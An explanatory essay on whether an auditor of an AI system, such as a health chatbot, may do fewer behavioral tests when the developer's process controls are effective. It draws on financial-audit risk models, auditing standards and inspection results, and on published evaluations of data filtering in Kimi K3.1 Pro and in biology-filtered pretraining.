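# Relying on development-process controls versus directly testing AI system behavior

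## The question and the terms it needs

An auditor of an AI system can examine how the developer works, such as who reviews the training data, who runs the evaluations and who approves the release. The auditor can also run the system and judge what it does. Financial auditors face a similar choice, and their rules let them examine fewer transactions once they have tested the company's own checks and found them effective. Whether an AI auditor may likewise test a system less when the developer's controls are effective is disputed, because a model learns its behavior in training rather than having it written by a developer.

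Suppose a company asks an auditor to certify that its health chatbot does not give dangerous dosing advice. The company's records are complete and in order. They include the pharmacists' reviews of the medical training data, a description of the safety training, the evaluation results, and the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved the release. The auditor could also spend months asking the chatbot about paracetamol for a toddler, warfarin alongside an antibiotic, or potassium for a patient with failing kidneys. Given the records, does the auditor still need five thousand of those conversations, fifty, or none?

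The company is invented, but real developers do keep this kind of evidence. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, in January 2026, it said it had worked for two years with more than 260 physicians, who had given feedback on the model's outputs over 600,000 times. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses by June. OpenAI was also grading its models against physician-written rubrics and monitoring live traffic, where the rate of health responses with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months.

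Outsiders have tested what such tools do. Researchers at a New York medical school found that ChatGPT Health may fail to send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. That test concerned urgency, not doses, and took place within weeks of the tool's launch, so it does not refute what OpenAI reported in June. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues tested doses in OpenEvidence, a search and decision-support tool for clinicians. They found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, *UW Researchers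 Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, 2026).

### What an auditor does

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as an independent, systematic and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of requirements. An outside firm's yearly examination of a company's financial statements is an audit, and so is the examination of the chatbot.

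Each requirement is an *audit criterion*. For a company's accounts, a criterion might be that the company records a sale only once the customer controls the goods. For the chatbot, it might be that no answer recommends more than the maximum dose that a named national formulary gives for the patient the user describes. Without agreed criteria, an auditor has little to certify. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, concludes that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice.

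Two competent auditors could reach opposite opinions of the same product if they used different criteria. OpenEvidence, for example, erred on the side of caution when Jia and colleagues tested its triage advice, but the Wisconsin researchers found that it got doses wrong. The criterion also determines how useful the developer's records are. If the criterion is "pharmacists review all medical training data", the records bear on it directly, and the auditor may not need to test the chatbot at all. The records are harder to rely on when the criterion is about the chatbot's behavior, because they describe what the developer did.

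*Assurance* is the confidence that an audit gives to the people who rely on its conclusion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial information, distinguishes two levels. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk, and reports only whether anything has come to light that suggests a material error. An annual audit gives reasonable assurance ("the statements give a true and fair view"), while a review of half-year figures usually gives limited assurance ("nothing has come to our attention"). The chatbot's auditor could likewise write that its dosing advice meets the criterion in all material respects, or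 only that the auditor found no sign that it doesn't.

The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*, which sets out the aims of a financial audit, describes even reasonable assurance, the stronger promise, as "high, but not absolute", because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. An auditor also looks only for *material* errors, those that could reasonably influence the economic decisions of the statements' users. For dosing advice, the natural counterpart is an error that could hurt someone, and how large such an error must be depends on the drug. The preprint *Don’t stop the heart* points out that even a small error in dosing potassium can cause a lethal disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

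A *control* is a measure an organization uses to prevent a failure, or to detect and correct it in time. In an accounts department, a second employee might match every supplier's invoice to an order and a delivery note before the company pays. At the chatbot's developer, a pharmacist might check every dosing example before it enters the training data. The pharmacist's check is a *development-process control* because it operates while the developer builds or approves the system. A filter that blocks certain answers in the live chatbot is also a control, but not a development-process control. Controls do not provide certainty either. The Australian standard-setter AUASB defines a company's system of internal control as one that its managers and staff maintain to provide reasonable assurance that the company meets its objectives, including reliable financial reporting.

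*AS 2301*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for auditors in the United States, divides the procedures an auditor uses to respond to risk into tests of controls and substantive procedures.

Auditors use a *test of controls* to check whether a control is well designed and was operating throughout the period. To test the design, they consider whether the control would prevent or catch a material error if competent people followed it. To test the operation, they check whether people did follow it. The PCAOB ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily yield, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. An auditor of accounts might pick forty payments from across the year, look for the record of each match, and redo the matching. The chatbot's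 auditor might pick forty batches of training data, look for the pharmacist's approval, and have another pharmacist repeat the review.

In a *substantive procedure*, an auditor looks directly for errors in the thing being audited, regardless of the controls. A financial auditor, for example, writes to customers to ask what they owe and compares their replies with the ledger. The AI counterpart is a *behavioral test*, in which the auditor runs the system on chosen inputs and judges what it does. The chatbot's auditor might ask it two thousand dosing questions and have pharmacists compare the answers with the formulary.

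The two procedures test different things, and a good result on one does not automatically imply a good result on the other. The PCAOB bars auditors from inferring that a control works solely from finding no errors in substantive procedures. Similarly, two thousand clean answers would not show that the pharmacists' data review is effective, because the developer might have skipped the review and been lucky.

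A developer's own evaluations work as a control when the developer will not release a model that fails them, even though they consist of running the model on questions, as behavioral tests do. An auditor who checks that the developer ran them honestly and acted on the results is testing that control. An auditor who writes new questions and puts them to the chatbot is conducting a behavioral test, and one who reruns the developer's questions is doing some of each.

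*Controls reliance* means doing less substantive testing because tests have shown that the controls are effective. Financial auditors use the audit risk model to work out how much less testing to do. The model multiplies the probability that an error arises by the probability that the controls miss it and the probability that the auditor misses it too. More exactly, then, the opening question is whether effective development-process controls may reduce the number of behavioral tests needed for a criterion about behavior at a fixed level of assurance, and by how much.

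### How a model gets its behavior

Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, considers the comparison with financial audit useful but warns that analogies can lead people to carry assumptions uncritically from one field into another. One difference between the fields is how the audited object is produced. Clerks and accounting software post ledger entries by rules that somebody wrote, whereas a chatbot's answers don't come from rules written in this way.

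The language model inside a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given some text, the procedure produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The chatbot writes all its answers this way, including advice about a dose. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish.

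Training starts with *pretraining*. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It may include pharmacology textbooks as well as forum posts by people who misremember their prescriptions. A training program takes a passage, looks up the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token, and computes a penalty, −ln p. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3; at 0.5, it is 0.7. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly.

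A model in this state continues text, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, with answers written by people or other models. For a health chatbot, some examples might show an assistant asking for a child's weight before it names a dose. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the same for drugs that no example mentions, and it often does.

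In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader can be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgments, or an automatic check. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The grader does not need to supply a correct answer. The developer shapes behavior by rewarding it, so the model may learn whatever habits earn high scores.

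In the next step, *evaluation*, the developer runs the model on sets of questions and grades its answers without changing any parameters. For example, OpenAI's HealthBench consists of realistic health conversations and physician-written rubrics for qualities such as accuracy and safety. If the results are poor, the developer returns to an earlier step. In practice, the steps overlap and repeat.

The last step is *release*, when managers decide that the model is good enough and engineers add standing instructions, filters and monitoring. Developers may then resume training to update the model while it is in use. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cautions that earlier performance figures are not guaranteed to hold after retraining, which is one reason an audit generally describes a system at a single point in time.

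Nobody writes the chatbot's behavior down as rules at any step. In an ordinary dose calculator, a programmer types the maximum dose into a line of code that an auditor can find and read, but the chatbot has no such line. Its developer may have written at length about how it should behave, but those words act on the model through training examples and scores, or as standing instructions that the model has learned to follow more or less reliably. An auditor with full access could inspect every parameter, and none would be the maximum dose of paracetamol. Researchers can partly decode what the parameters do, but not nearly well enough to extract a list of dosing rules.

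The auditor also cannot try everything. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum observes that the only way to know a machine-learning system's exact output in all circumstances would be to test all possible inputs, which is impossible for a system in real use. A modest hypothetical test might cover every combination of 500 drugs, 10 age bands, 5 levels of kidney function, 20 other medicines the patient might be taking and 100 ways of wording the question. That makes 50 million questions, without counting any follow-up messages. A pharmacist who checked one answer a minute would need more than 400 years of full-time work. Automatic grading would be faster, but the auditor would then have to trust the grader.

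### Two neighboring questions

Whether good governance is worth having and whether it allows an auditor to test less are separate questions. A developer that reviews its data and evaluates its models before release may well build safer systems than one that does neither, but this general tendency alone does not justify testing even one fewer conversation. Controls reliance requires more because the auditor has to draw a conclusion about one particular system, against one criterion, at a stated level of assurance.

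The question about the chatbot is also separate from whether anyone should audit AI developers at all. The usual case for auditing is that developers know far more about their systems than users or regulators do. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum presents audit as one remedy for this imbalance, alongside mandatory transparency and approval before a system enters the market. People also disagree about who should do the auditing. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders do not regard a company's internal audits as credible and independent. The chatbot question assumes that both issues are settled and that an independent auditor, who already has the records, must decide how to spend the time.

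Approaches to AI auditing differ in focus. A *process-centered audit* mainly judges the developer's organization and procedures, an approach Mökander calls process-oriented. An *outcome-centered audit* mainly judges the system's outputs and effects, as in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's "empirical audit".

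## Why financial auditors test less when controls work

In the earlier example, a second employee matches each invoice to an order and a delivery note, at a company that makes 20,000 payments a year. An auditor who knows nothing about the matching has to trace a fairly large sample of payments to their documents, because no other check would catch a serious error before the auditor issues a clean opinion. If the matching works, it has already stopped many of the errors, and the auditor can accept a weaker test. The appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, expresses this reasoning as a formula.

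### The audit risk model

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Each term is a probability:

- *AR*, audit risk, is the chance that a material error remains in an account after the auditor has finished. The auditor decides how much of this risk to accept, and the PCAOB's illustration uses 5%.
- *IR*, inherent risk, is the chance that such an error would arise if the company had no controls.
- *CR*, control risk, is the chance that the controls neither prevent the error nor detect it in time. An auditor who believes that the matching would stop such errors about half the time puts CR at 50%.
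- *AP* is the chance that the auditor's analytical procedures and other relevant substantive tests miss an error that got past the controls. In an analytical procedure, the auditor compares a figure with an estimate of what it should be, such as a landlord's rental income with the number of flats times the average rent.
- *TD* is the chance that a *test of details*, the item-by-item check of a sample, misses an error that got past everything else.

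AP and TD together make up detection risk, the auditor's own chance of missing the error.

Suppose 1,000 companies have payments that would all contain a material error if nobody checked them (IR 100%). Controls that work half the time leave 500 companies with an error. The auditors do no analytical work (AP 100%), so all 500 errors reach the test of details. If that test misses one error in ten, 50 of the 1,000 companies, the 5% the auditors were willing to accept, get a clean opinion on accounts with a material error.

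With no working controls, all 1,000 errors would reach the test of details, which could miss at most 5% of them. With controls that stop nine errors in ten, only 100 would reach it, and a test that missed half of those would be good enough. In general, TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP). The multiplication is valid only if each factor is the chance of missing the errors that earlier checks let through, so a flaw that defeats two checks at once can make it invalid.

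### From a risk to a sample size

A simplified scheme can convert TD, which is a probability, into a number of payments to check. Suppose the auditor can tolerate errors in up to 5% of payments, picks payments at random, and accepts the account only if every payment in the sample is right. If 5% of all payments are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no wrong payment is about 0.95ⁿ. The auditor therefore needs the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than TD, which is ln(TD) / ln(0.95), rounded up.

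The table applies this to the PCAOB's example, with audit risk at 5% and inherent risk at 100%.

| Control risk | TD with no other substantive tests (AP 100%) | Payments to check | TD if other tests miss half the errors (AP 50%) | Payments to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 | 10% | 45 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 | 20% | 32 |
| 30% | 16.7% | 35 | 33.3% | 22 |
| 10% | 50% | 14 | 100% | none |

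Because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the risk, halving control risk removes 13 or 14 payments from the sample, whatever the starting point. An auditor who believes that the controls stop half of all errors can therefore test only slightly fewer payments. The sample becomes very small only if the auditor believes that the controls stop nearly all errors.

In the bottom right cell, the auditor may not need a test of details, but has done other substantive work that would catch half the errors. The same is true wherever the PCAOB's own table drops the test of details. If controls are the only other source of assurance, the auditor still has to check 14 payments even when control risk is as low as 10%.

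The scheme simplifies real audits by ignoring the amounts of money involved and counting each payment only as right or wrong. Real auditors set a *tolerable misstatement*, the most by which an account can be wrong without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong, and they individually examine any item larger than that. The scheme also makes no allowance for expected errors, which would require a larger sample. When auditors do find errors in a sample, they project them onto the whole account. For example, if a sample of every twentieth item contains $3,000 of overstatements, that suggests $60,000 in total.

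The scheme also does not account for an auditor who looks at a forged delivery note and sees nothing wrong. The PCAOB calls this *nonsampling risk*, and its model assumes that the audit firm's quality controls have made it negligible. The model's other inputs are judgments, and the PCAOB warns that it is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every factor.

### What an auditor needs before relying on a control

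Auditors need evidence before they can assume a control risk of 10%. In AS 2301, the PCAOB requires them to set control risk at the maximum if the necessary controls are missing or ineffective, or if the auditors lack sufficient evidence that the controls work. An untested control therefore doesn't reduce the sample, even if it is excellent.

To assess control risk below the maximum, the auditor needs evidence that the control was well designed and worked during the entire *period of reliance*, the part of the year for which the auditor plans to rely on it. If the company introduced invoice matching in July, the auditor cannot use it to justify a smaller sample of payments from the spring. If the auditor tested the matching in September, they need further evidence for the rest of the year, and more of it if the control has changed since. The auditor also needs more persuasive evidence the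 more heavily they rely on the control. Finding no errors in a sample of payments cannot replace testing the control.

Auditors can use the same arithmetic to test a control, counting lapses in the control instead of wrong payments. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds no lapses in 60 items may conclude, with an acceptably low risk of being wrong, that the true lapse rate is no more than 5%. Two lapses may be too many to support that conclusion. A payment that lacks the required approval may still be proper, so a given rate of lapses would ordinarily produce a lower rate of errors.

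The auditor cannot get a value for CR from the sixty clean items alone. They show how regularly employees carry out the matching, but CR also depends on what share of material errors the matching catches when they do. The auditor has to judge that share from the control's design, by asking what could go wrong with a payment and whether comparing the three documents would reveal it. For example, the matching would not catch a false invoice backed by a forged order and delivery note. The PCAOB's table accordingly labels control risk the auditor's "subjective assessment".

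If the tests show that the control doesn't work, the auditor can test another control over the same risk, or assess control risk as higher and do more substantive work.

Relying on controls does not always save time. In the simplified scheme, lowering assessed control risk from 100% to 10% means testing 45 fewer payments, but the auditor may have examined 60 items to justify the lower assessment. The PCAOB lets auditors leave control risk at the maximum and rely on substantive procedures where those are sufficient. Testing a control is more attractive if the control covers several accounts, or if checking each item takes less time than tracing a payment.

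At large American public companies, the auditor has to test controls anyway, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a separate opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for that work, auditors design their control tests to serve both the audit of internal control and the audit of the financial statements. If they find evidence that control risk is low, they can ordinarily do less work on the financial statements.

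### Why some direct testing remains

The PCAOB requires substantive procedures for each relevant assertion of each significant account, however low the control risk. An *assertion* is a claim implicit in the accounts, for example that the recorded payments happened or that the list of debts is complete. For *significant risks*, which include every risk of fraud, the auditor must also perform tests of details aimed specifically at the risk.

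One reason is that the people who run the controls can defeat them. Two employees can collude, or a finance director can tell the second employee to approve an invoice without looking. The PCAOB notes that auditors ordinarily need more substantive evidence where management could more easily override the controls. A second reason is that the auditor's risk assessment is a judgment and may miss something. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives both reasons in its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022).

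That document is the British text of ISA 330, the international counterpart of AS 2301. Under both standards, auditors who want to rely on controls must test them and must still do some substantive work on everything material. ISA 330 lets an auditor use evidence from earlier audits for a control that hasn't changed, provided that the auditor confirms this each year and retests the control at least once in every third audit. This does not apply to controls over significant risks. The PCAOB, by contrast, requires some evidence about each relied-on control every year, although earlier results can reduce the amount.

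ISA 330 is also more flexible about significant risks, requiring tests of details only if the auditor relies on substantive procedures alone. An auditor who has tested the controls may combine those tests with analytical procedures instead.

The international rule may soon loosen further. In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed dropping the requirement that auditors perform substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation paper, tests of controls alone could then be an adequate response to a risk if the inherent risk is not at the higher end of the range, the risk is not a significant one, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

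The IAASB wants auditors to rely more on their risk assessments, which it has already made more rigorous in another standard. In exchange, it would require them to evaluate at the end whether their evidence is sufficient. In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) expects auditors to spend more effort documenting their judgment when they conclude that tests of controls are enough.

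These revisions are not final. IAASB is accepting comments on its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) until December 15, 2026, and aims to finalize the standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The new rules would apply to financial years that begin about 18 months after approval, so probably from 2029.

### When the auditor has to test controls

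Both standards also require the auditor to test controls when substantive procedures alone cannot provide enough evidence, even if doing so saves no work.

A company that sells mobile data by the megabyte might process its sales without any paper. Its network measures each customer's use, one program prices it, and another posts the revenue. An auditor can compare a posted charge with the usage log, but the log also comes from the company's own system. If the network failed to log some of the use, no sample of posted charges will reveal it, because, as the PCAOB points out in its sampling standard, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor of a company that ships goods can solve this problem by sampling from another source, such as shipping documents. The data seller has no such documents, so its auditor has to find out whether the controls over the measuring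 and posting are effective.

The PCAOB applies the same reasoning to some accounting estimates that come from complex models, where it may also be impossible to design substantive tests that are sufficient alone. Auditors must also test controls when this is necessary to support the accuracy and completeness of information they use in other procedures. For example, an auditor who picks overdue invoices from a computer-generated list needs some reason to believe the list is complete.

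The FRC acknowledges that in rare cases, a company's lack of controls may make it impossible to obtain enough evidence. Testing more transactions would not help in those cases, so the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

### Why one test of a program can cover many transactions

Suppose the company replaces the second employee with software that blocks a payment whenever the invoice, order and delivery note disagree. The auditor needed dozens of items from across the year to test the employee's matching, because a person can be careful in March and rushed in December. The software applies the same rule every time. If the auditor enters one set of documents that agree and one that don't, and the program pays the first and blocks the second, that is good evidence of how it treats other invoices of those kinds. The FRC says that auditors may not need to test an automated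 control more extensively, "because of the inherent consistency of IT processing".

The PCAOB's AS 2201 allows *benchmarking*, in which auditors carry evidence about an automated control forward from year to year. The auditor tests the program that runs the control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may skip that test after verifying that the program has not changed since the baseline, for instance from a report of its compilation dates. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must continue to test them. Benchmarking suits purchased software especially well if the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code.

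An auditor can rely on a single test for thousands of transactions because the program that processes them follows a fixed rule and the company prevents unauthorized changes to it. A developer can also freeze an AI model's parameters, but nobody wrote the rules that determine its answers.

A program can stop working as a control even if nobody has changed it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, a program calculates interest from a table of rates, so it produces the wrong interest if someone enters a wrong rate. In another, a programmer assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts, so the control fails once the company starts posting credits as negative amounts. In both cases, the code is the same but the data differs from what the auditor tested. The PCAOB therefore expects auditors to establish a new baseline from time to time, and to consider changes in business conditions when deciding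 how soon to do so.

### What audit firms do

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) gives evidence on how far firms cut their testing in practice. The researchers asked the sampling experts at the national offices of six large firms, including the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), open-ended questions.

For tests of controls, the firms typically expected no lapses, tolerated a lapse rate of 5% to 10%, and mostly wanted 90% to 95% confidence. These figures imply samples of 22 to 59 items. The firms used sampling less often for automated controls than for manual ones.

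The range was much wider for tests of details. One firm required 95% confidence when there was a significant risk, control risk was high and analytical procedures were ineffective. It accepted 30% when inherent and control risk were both low and analytical procedures were effective. In the simplified scheme above, an auditor would have to test 59 payments for 95% confidence and seven for 30%. Controls account for only part of the difference, because the inherent risk and the analytical procedures changed too. Most of the firms' actual samples contained between 10 and 100 items.

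Christensen and colleagues asked about policies, so their results don't show how well audit teams followed them. PCAOB inspectors check this by reviewing completed audits. Their 2012 report covered 309 audits that they had inspected in 2010 at eight large firms. In 46 of them (15%), the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal control. In 39 of those 46 (85%), it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements, as Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls* reports. In the 2011 inspections, for which some reports were not yet final, the share of audits with too little evidence on internal control rose to 22%, and about 82% of those failures also affected the opinion on the financial statements.

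Some audit teams had failed to identify and test the controls that addressed the main risks. Others had tested a control partway through the year without gathering enough evidence about the remaining months, or had not sufficiently tested the computer-generated reports that important controls depended on. Teams also had trouble testing *management review controls*, such as a manager's monthly comparison of results with the budget, because a signature on the comparison does not show whether the manager would have noticed a material error.

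Under the audit risk model, such a failure can make the auditor's opinion on the accounts less reliable. Suppose an auditor puts control risk at 10% and so checks only 14 payments, but the control stops only half of the errors. If 5% of payments are wrong, a sample of 14 will contain no errors about 49% of the time, so the true audit risk is roughly 24%, not the intended 5%. If the control stops nothing, the risk is about 49%.

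The 85% overlap is consistent with this mechanism but does not prove it, because an overworked or badly trained team may do both kinds of testing poorly without one failure causing the other. The PCAOB's report included staff losses, workload and insufficient training among the possible root causes, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finds common threads in ICFR audit deficiencies* (2012). It would help to know how often the opinion on the accounts lacked support in the 263 audits where the control work passed, but the published summaries don't give that figure.

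Problems with control testing were still common in the 2012 inspections. Compliance Week reported that inspectors found 17 of KPMG's 50 inspected audits deficient and objected to its internal control work in 14 audits. Some firms responded to the inspections by doing more direct testing, at least of revenue. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that on audits under PCAOB standards, its teams could no longer rely on analytical procedures alone for revenue and had to test the details of at least 25 items.

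Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the share of inspected Big Four audits without enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The two other large firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33%. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these rates don't apply to audits in general.

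The Big Four's improvement in inspection results from 2024 to 2025 may not entirely reflect better auditing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000, which leaves better auditing or more lenient inspection. The post leans toward leniency because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. But the inspection process is confidential, and the post calls its own explanation speculative.

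The recent rates also combine failures in testing controls with failures in substantive work, so it is unclear from them whether over-reliance on controls has become rarer. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that Grant Thornton's nine deficient audits mainly involved testing of controls, substantive testing or both. Ho and Flook note that the most common deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton concerned estimates and the data or reports that auditors used in their substantive tests.

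Accounts that received a deficient audit are seldom found to be materially wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an industry body, counts one restatement among the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025, although the inspectors found about 39 of them deficient. This is consistent with the model, because an auditor who tests too little still gives the right opinion if no error arose or if the company's controls caught it. But a company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error, so the count may miss undiscovered errors.

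## Kinds of control over an AI system and what each acts on

An auditor has to know what a control acts on before asking whether it works. Few of the controls in the health chatbot's records involve checking each answer before the user sees it, the way a clerk who matches invoices checks each payment before it goes out. A release meeting affects what managers decide, and a pharmacist's edits to the training data affect what the model learns, but neither involves checking the answer a particular parent gets about paracetamol.

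A *procedural control* governs who decides, checks or records, without itself changing the model. Examples include sign-offs, documentation, risk committees and rules about who may access the parameters.

A *behavior-shaping control* changes what the model learns. A developer can filter the training data, fine-tune the model on examples of safe answers (safety fine-tuning), or give unsafe answers low scores during reinforcement learning.

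A *runtime control*, such as a filter that blocks answers, acts on individual inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. Development-process controls include procedural and behavior-shaping controls but not runtime controls.

One activity can involve two classes of control. When a pharmacist deletes a wrong dose from the training data, the deletion shapes behavior, but the rule that a pharmacist must sign every batch before training is procedural. An auditor could find every signature and still not know whether the pharmacists deleted the right things. Standing instructions, such as to ask for a child's weight, are harder to classify. They count as runtime controls because software adds them to each conversation without changing the model's parameters, but how well they work depends on how well the model has learned to follow them.

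Other papers divide the field differently. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) separates audits of an AI system from audits of its provider's internal controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the technical and organizational systems around it, and of governance. Its model-level audits cover both safety training and the classifiers that block harmful outputs. An auditor deciding what to rely on should separate the two, because safety training changes the model wherever it runs, while a classifier protects only users of products that include it.

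### Procedural controls

Auditors can test procedural controls through interviews, documents and walkthroughs, much as they test controls in an accounts department. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which the developer's safety framework stopped or materially changed a release. They also suggest comparing release decisions with the developer's written risk limits and checking whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. If a committee has never stopped a release, the auditor can't easily tell whether all the models it reviewed were good or it simply approves everything.

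A clean result shows that people followed the procedure, but it provides little evidence about the model's behavior, because a committee can only act on problems that people bring to it. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies when attackers broke in through known, unpatched vulnerabilities in 2017.

Governance audits are also the cheapest of the three types in their comparison, and their findings stay valid the longest because decision rights change less often than models. But this stability is a reason for caution if the criterion is about behavior, because a developer could replace the chatbot's model with a worse one without changing the committee's charter, and the audit's findings about the committee would still be true.

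Some procedural controls, such as letting only a few engineers alter a model's parameters and logging every change, give an auditor some reason to believe that the model in use is the one the developer tested. Financial auditors rely on similar controls over program changes when they use the result of an earlier test of an automated control instead of repeating it. Access limits and change logs can't show whether the original test was any good.

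### Behavior-shaping controls

A behavior-shaping control acts on the model's parameters through the training data or the scores. An auditor can check that a data filter operated by reading its rules, inspecting the log of what it removed, and running documents with known errors through it. For safety training, the auditor can compare the examples and scores with the developer's policy. Gomez and colleagues also suggest tracing troubling outputs back through the data pipeline to their sources.

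These checks do not show how much the control changed the model's behavior. With invoice matching, the auditor could estimate from the design what share of errors the control would catch. Nobody can do this reliably for a data filter, because its effect depends on what the model learns from the remaining data. Data that passes the filter can also still make a model misbehave. The best way to measure the effect is to train two versions of the model that differ only in the control, and test both.

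Developers have seldom published such comparisons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that some leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

**Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro.** In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot published a comparison of this kind with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Moonshot found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security-related content in the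 general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed the cyber-related data from both places and kept the general coding skills. Moonshot then ran an in-house test in which the model had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained with the cyber-related data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

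Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the ability remained. The new training would otherwise have added 57 percentage points to K3's score, and the removal reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. This is probably because writing an exploit uses the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot meant to keep. An auditor who checked only that the data was gone would have found nothing wrong.

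Moonshot designed and ran this test itself. Outsiders can test a released model, and two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had tested the predecessor's cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The 90.5% is harder to check because it comes from a different version than the one released. An auditor would also want to know the number of tasks, because with 100 tasks per version, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty even if the removal had no effect.

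Whether 81% is a failure depends on the audit criterion. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that push the frontier of hacking ability, and it says the model remains behind the best closed models. If that is right, the model meets Moonshot's criterion, but it would fail one that required it to be unable to write working exploits.

**Filtering biology out of pretraining.** O'Brien and colleagues could make a cleaner comparison because they trained their models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Before training some of the models, they removed documents about biology that could have both benign and dangerous uses. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

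The researchers then tested the models on questions about harmless biology, as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four options together. In the *cloze* format, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so it can't compare the options.

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter | Random guessing |
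|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Stand-in questions, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | varies by test |

On the cloze questions, the filter removed all the knowledge the test could detect. On the multiple-choice questions, it removed only about two fifths of the score above chance. An auditor could therefore judge the same control on the same model fully effective or less than half effective, depending on the question format. Multiple-choice scores can be misleading because models pick up cues from the options. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%. The researchers had removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but some cues may have remained.

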